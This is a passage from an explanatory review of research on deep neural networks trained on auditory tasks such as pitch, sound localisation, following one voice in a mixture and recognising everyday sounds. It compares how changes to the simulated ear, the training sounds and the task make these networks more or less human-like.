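In another version, Saddler and colleagues replaced the simulated ear with 100 filters that the networks learned from raw waveforms. These networks could get little pitch information from high partials, and two of the five experiments gave clearly less human-like results. But Li and colleagues found human-like frequency resolution in separation networks that also started from raw waveforms. Their networks had a different task and more varied sounds, so a network may need to do more than estimate pitch to learn a human-like ear. Saddler and colleagues similarly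 suggest that many tasks have shaped the cochlea.

### Pitch in an altered world

Speech and musical instruments have more energy at low frequencies than at high ones. To test whether this explains the reliance on low partials, Saddler and colleagues kept the simulated human ear and trained networks on synthetic tones. When the tones had more energy at low frequencies, as speech and music do, the networks again relied on low partials. When the tones had more energy at high frequencies, the networks judged pitch well from high partials and badly from low ones. This pattern was nearly the reverse of the human one, with a correlation of −0.98. A listener with a human ear therefore doesn't have to rely on low partials.

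Background noise during training also mattered. Networks trained in noise could judge pitch to within 1% even when the lowest partial present was anywhere from the second to the fifth, as people can when the fundamental is missing. Networks trained with less noise or none did much worse once the first two partials were absent. Without noise, the lowest partials are always audible and a network can ignore the rest, but a network trained in noise has to use whichever partials it can still detect.

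The effect of noise fits the convergent abstraction hypothesis, since a human trait grew weaker as the researchers removed a particular pressure. It doesn't count against the natural abstraction hypothesis, because the theory of natural latents requires agreement on observables, and networks trained on different sounds don't have it. In every version the networks still estimated fundamental frequency, because the task required it, but the training sounds changed the evidence they used.

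Networks trained only on music discriminated pitch more finely than networks trained only on speech, at least for tones with low partials. Musicians also discriminate pitch more finely than other people. Saddler and colleagues' simple explanation is that the test tones are steady and so resemble instrument notes more than speech.

### Echoes and the two ears

People judge how far left or right a sound is partly by comparing what reaches each ear. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly earlier and is usually louder there. The outer ear also changes the balance of frequencies depending on the sound's direction, which helps people judge height. In *Deep neural network models of sound localization reveal how perception is adapted*, Francl and McDermott (2020) gave a network simulated human ears and trained it to locate sounds in virtual rooms with noise and echoes. It located sounds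 accurately in realistic conditions. Networks trained in unnatural conditions, such as rooms without echoes, located sounds less like people do. The McGovern Institute's *Where did that sound come from* (2022) reports that how they failed depended on the training environment.

If the same sound comes from two places a few milliseconds apart, people hear it at the place where it started first. This illusion, called the precedence effect, makes sense in a world with echoes, because an echo travels further than the direct sound and arrives later. Griffith, Hess and McDermott (2026) report in *Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures of human selective listening* that networks trained to locate sounds among echoes show the effect, while those trained without echoes do not. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts this difference, because the illusion comes from a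 regularity in the world that was missing from the echo-free training.

Saddler and McDermott (2024), in *Models optimized for real-world tasks reveal the task-dependent necessity of precise temporal coding*, changed the simulated ear instead. They trained some networks to locate sounds and others to recognise both words and voices, with phase locking limited to 3,000, 1,000, 320 or 50 Hz. At 320 and 50 Hz, the networks that located sounds lost sensitivity to the time difference between the ears. They made up for it by becoming more sensitive than people to low-frequency differences in loudness between the ears, but they became much worse at telling apart nearby positions off to the side. They still showed the precedence effect at every limit, presumably because they could compare the loudness at the two ears when a sound began.

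With the normal limit of 3,000 Hz, the networks detected time differences between the ears at higher frequencies than people can. People stop noticing these differences in pure tones above about 1,500 Hz, but the networks still detected differences of around 20 millionths of a second at 2,500 Hz. In the brain, signals from the two ears pass through several connections before they meet, and each connection blurs their timing. Saddler and McDermott imitated this by keeping the two ears separate during the first stages of the network. The networks then lost their advantage at high frequencies but located natural sounds in noise just as well. So the 1,500 Hz limit may come from human anatomy, and it may have persisted because it has little effect on how well people locate natural sounds. If so, there is no reason to expect the same limit in a learner with different anatomy.

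### Words, voices and confidence

The networks that recognised words and voices shared every stage except the last, which was separate for each task. This makes them useful for comparing the tasks, because the simulated ear, the recordings and nearly all the weights were the same. Reducing the phase-locking limit from 3,000 to 50 Hz lowered accuracy in noise by 10.5 percentage points for voices but only 2.1 for words.

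When Saddler and McDermott raised or lowered the pitch of celebrities' voices or made them inharmonic, people found the voices harder to recognise but could still recognise words in speech altered in the same ways. Networks with phase locking up to at least 320 Hz showed the same contrast. Networks limited to 50 Hz recognised the altered voices better than the human pattern would suggest, apparently because they had not learned to use pitch and so were less affected when it changed. How much a network depends on harmonicity can therefore vary with both its task and the phase-locking limit of its simulated ear.

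In *Task-optimized models of sensory uncertainty reproduce human confidence judgments*, Govindarajan, Alavilli and McDermott (2025) trained networks to estimate how likely a sound was to come from each direction. A network did best if its spread of probabilities matched its actual errors. Ordinary training instead rewards a network for giving the right answer as high a probability as possible, which tends to make it overconfident. In one experiment, people located sounds and bet between one and five cents on each answer. They bet less on pure tones, which are hard to locate, than on broad noise. The network's confidence closely matched the human bets, with a correlation of 0.94, although it was not trained on any human bets. A similar approach worked for pitch.

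### Following one voice in a mixture

In all these experiments, the task specified which sound to judge. At a party, though, a listener has to pick out one voice from several, and a network trained only to name "the word" has no indication of whose word to report. Griffith and colleagues solved this by playing their network a two-second clip of the target voice, called the cue, before each mixture. The network then had to identify which of 800 words the same person was saying in the middle of a new two-second clip.

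Griffith and colleagues trained the network on about four million examples, set in simulated rooms with one to six competing sounds, some of them other talkers and some noises. In half the examples, every sound came from the same place, so the network could not rely on location alone. Its input came from two simulated cochleas. To avoid depending on the quirks of one design, they trained ten architectures and averaged their results.

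The network selects the target voice with multiplicative gains, which are numbers that turn the activity of each unit up or down. Neurons tuned to features of an attended sound show similar changes. The calculation at each stage begins with the cue. The network records how active each unit was on average while the cue played, written m below, and converts this into a gain g:

g = θ₁ + (1 − θ₁) / (1 + e^(−θ₂(m − θ₃)))

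Here θ₁ is the lowest possible gain, θ₂ sets how sharply the gain rises, and θ₃ is the activity at which the gain is halfway between its lowest value and 1. All units in a stage share these three settings, but each unit's gain depends on its own activity. When the mixture arrives, the network multiplies each unit's activity by its gain at every moment. It then normalises the results, rescaling them by their overall average and spread, and passes them to the next set of filters. Training adjusts these settings along with the network's other weights, and rewards only correct words.

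As an invented example, suppose that θ₁ is 0.1, θ₂ is 10 and θ₃ is 0.5, and that the target has a low voice and the competing talker a high one:

| What the unit responds to | Average activity during cue | Gain | Activity for mixture | Activity after gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low pitch | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.8 | 0.79 |
| High pitch | 0.1 | 0.12 | 1.0 | 0.12 |
| A tone colour that both voices share | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.33 |

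The competing voice produces the strongest response in the mixture, but after the network applies the gains, the target's pitch dominates. If both talkers had low voices, the same gains would let both through, and the network could easily output the wrong talker's word.

People make this mistake too. The 195 listeners in one experiment reported the competing talker's words more often when that talker was the same sex as the target, and when the target was quieter. The network made similar mistakes in the same conditions, though slightly less often. Both did better when the competing talker spoke Mandarin rather than English. The network had trained only on English speech, and the listeners were native English speakers. Griffith and colleagues suggest that some failures of human attention are unavoidable because voices share so many features.

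Another 90 people heard normal, inharmonic and whispered speech. Without a competing talker, all three were about equally intelligible. With a competing talker, inharmonic speech was somewhat harder to understand than normal speech and whispered speech was much harder, as Popham and colleagues had found. The network's performance followed the same order, also only when there was a competing talker. Griffith and colleagues also recorded responses to mixtures in which only one voice was inharmonic or whispered, but they analysed only the mixtures in which both voices were of the same kind. The unused responses could help to show whether people group the target's partials together or cancel the background's.

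### Two predictions and four altered designs

Testing a network takes little effort, so Griffith and colleagues could try every combination of positions for the target and a competing talker. The results suggested two effects that nobody had clearly established in people. Moving the competing talker sideways helped the network far more than moving the talker up or down. The network also needed a much wider separation when the target was off to one side than when it was straight ahead.

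Griffith and colleagues found both effects in people using an array of loudspeakers, testing 33 listeners for the first and 28 for the second. The listeners did somewhat better than the network overall, mainly because they improved with practice. Successful predictions are stronger evidence than a match with known results, because the researchers could not have chosen the design to fit results they did not yet have. But both effects concern location and probably depend on how sound reaches two ears on a human head, so they are weaker evidence about which partials a listener groups together.

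Griffith and colleagues also compared each network stage's response to the mixture with its responses to the target alone and to the competing talker alone. In early stages, the response to the mixture resembled the responses to both voices about equally. In all ten architectures, it came to resemble the response to the target more closely only in late stages. Recordings from human brains also show the attended voice becoming dominant relatively late. The comparison shows where the network selects a voice, but not where it groups particular partials into that voice.

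To test whether the gains were necessary, Griffith and colleagues trained four alternative designs on the same examples. One had no gains and instead received the cue and the mixture side by side, so it could learn its own way of using the cue. The others applied gains only to the cochleagram, only near the end of the network, or after normalisation rather than before. All four matched people less well than the original design did. Across the experimental conditions, the original design accounted for 96% of the variation in human results, the design without gains for 86%, and the one with late gains for only 45%. The late-gain design also got no benefit from separating the voices in space.

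The design without gains still reproduced most of the human pattern, so the task and training sounds account for much of the similarity. Griffith and colleagues think a larger network with more training data would probably learn to imitate the gains. If so, building them in only supplies something that the task favours anyway. That would fit the natural abstraction hypothesis, but nobody has yet trained such a network.

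### Everyday sounds among others

Speech is a special case because people have so much practice with it. Alavilli and McDermott's *From sound to source* extended the comparison to 51 kinds of everyday sound. In one experiment, 196 people heard scenes made of one to five overlapping sounds and said whether a particular kind of sound, such as coughing, had been present. In another, 170 people heard single sounds, each with one of 68 distortions, including echoes, missing frequencies and short stretches played backwards.

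Networks trained on 1.5 million artificial scenes did worse as the number of sounds rose, much as people did. They also tended to do poorly on the same kinds of sound as people, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.88. A simple classifier applied directly to the cochleagram did much worse than people. Networks first trained on larger and more varied collections, including the soundtracks of YouTube videos, matched people best.

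People coped with distortion better than every network did, especially when a filter removed part of the frequency range. Alavilli and McDermott suggest that people have more experience of filtered sounds because they hear things through walls and windows. Adding such sounds to the training set would be an easy way to test this. The experiments did not alter harmonicity or onset, so they do not show how the networks handle several sounds at once. A network could recognise coughing in a scene from a few distinctive features without separating the cough from the other sounds.

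### Why does inharmonic speech defeat separation networks but not this one?

In Parikh and colleagues' experiment, a jitter of 3% of the fundamental frequency almost stopped two separation networks from working. In Griffith and colleagues' experiment, inharmonic speech with a jitter of up to 30% impaired the network only modestly. The two kinds of network differ in task, front end and training sounds. No experiment has changed these one at a time, so any explanation for the difference in results is partly conjecture.

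The task is the best-supported explanation. A separation network has to assign every partial to the right source, whereas a network that recognises words can rely on the changing pattern of energy, which inharmonic speech largely keeps. Saddler and McDermott's results show that the task can matter this much, because inharmonicity impaired voice recognition but not word recognition in the same network. But those results are for one voice at a time, and in noise inharmonicity did make their networks worse at recognising words.

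The cue may also help. The attention network is given the target voice alone before the mixture, whereas a separation network gets no example of either voice. In the inharmonic condition, the cue, target and competing voice all had the same pattern of jitter, so the network could not have used that pattern to tell the voices apart. It must have used other features, such as tone colour or the height of the partials.

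Conv-TasNet seemed to rely partly on pitch to keep each voice in the same output. If inharmonic speech disrupts this, the network might separate the voices well at each moment but swap them between outputs, which would sharply lower its score. Researchers could test this speculation by scoring short stretches of the output separately, using the best pairing of outputs with voices for each stretch.

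The training sounds are another plausible explanation. Parikh and colleagues' networks learned only from pairs of voices, while the attention network learned from speech with echoes and up to six competing sounds. Noise and other voices often hide some of a voice's partials, so a network that needed a complete harmonic pattern would do badly in such training. The pitch experiments support this indirectly, since noise in training changed which partials the networks used. Li, Chen and Seeber's Conv-TasNet, which learned from many kinds of sound, also tolerated inharmonic speech better than Parikh and colleagues' networks did. Both had to output waveforms, so the task can't be the whole explanation.

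The evidence for the front end is weaker. The attention network's simulated cochlea has only 40 filters, and the high-frequency ones are much wider than the shifts in Parikh and colleagues' speech. But the simulation keeps fine timing up to about 4,000 Hz, so the jitter still reaches later stages. Parikh and colleagues also reported that separation networks with a fixed spectrogram had the same weakness. A better test would train one network to name words and another to return waveforms, using the same simulated cochlea, cues and mixtures, and then test both on the same inharmonic speech.

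### Results from other laboratories

Josh McDermott's laboratory at MIT produced nearly all of these experiments. Most use a simulated cochlea followed by a convolutional network, and the later studies reuse architectures that had already matched people well. Griffith and colleagues, for instance, chose their ten architectures from 13 that had succeeded in earlier work. A peculiarity of these designs could therefore affect several studies at once. But the same laboratory also ran the metamer experiments and the tests of separation networks on illusions, which are among the strongest evidence that networks differ from people.

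Chakrabarty and Elhilali's experiments and Li and colleagues' work on separation networks provide independent evidence that grouping cues can emerge from natural sounds. Most other independent work is about locating sounds. *Deep neural network model of sound localization replicates "what" and "where" representations* describes a network trained only to locate sounds, which were of six types and came from 394 positions at three levels of loudness. Its middle layer still formed six clusters, one for each type, but did not separate sounds by loudness.

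*What and where manifolds emerge and align with perception in deep neural network models* (2026) reports a similar result for type of voice and reverberation, and finds that the distances between the clusters matched human behaviour. A network can learn categories that its task doesn't require, as we would expect from the natural abstraction hypothesis. However, the clusters followed similarity in frequency content, which affects how a sound should be located, so the categories may have been more useful for the task than they appear.

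Another independent study, *Learning spatial hearing via innate mechanisms*, trains a network to locate sounds without exact labels, which no animal receives. The network learns from the rough feedback of a smaller, fixed circuit that can only tell left from right. No other laboratory appears to have repeated the pitch experiments with altered ears and sounds, or the experiments on attention. The table lists the main changes and their effects.

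| Condition | Manipulation | Human trait gained or lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ear | Phase locking limited to 1,000 Hz or less, pitch task | Loses human-like precision |
| Ear | Cochlear filters twice as wide or half as wide | Keeps the reliance on low partials |
| Ear | Filters learned from raw waveforms, pitch task | Loses most pitch information from high partials |
| Ear | Phase locking limited to 320 Hz or less, location task | Loses sensitivity to time differences between the ears, keeps the precedence effect |
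| Design | Signals from the two ears meet later | Gains the human upper limit for time differences |
| Sounds | Tones with more energy at high frequencies | Reverses the reliance on low partials |
| Sounds | No background noise | Loses much of the ability to hear a missing fundamental |
| Sounds | No echoes | Loses the precedence effect |
| Sounds | Larger and more varied recordings | Gains a closer match to human recognition of everyday sounds |
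| Task | Recognising voices instead of words | Gains a human-like dependence on harmonicity |
| Task | Estimating probabilities instead of one best answer | Gains human-like confidence |
| Design | Gains only near the end of the network | Loses the benefit of separating voices in space |
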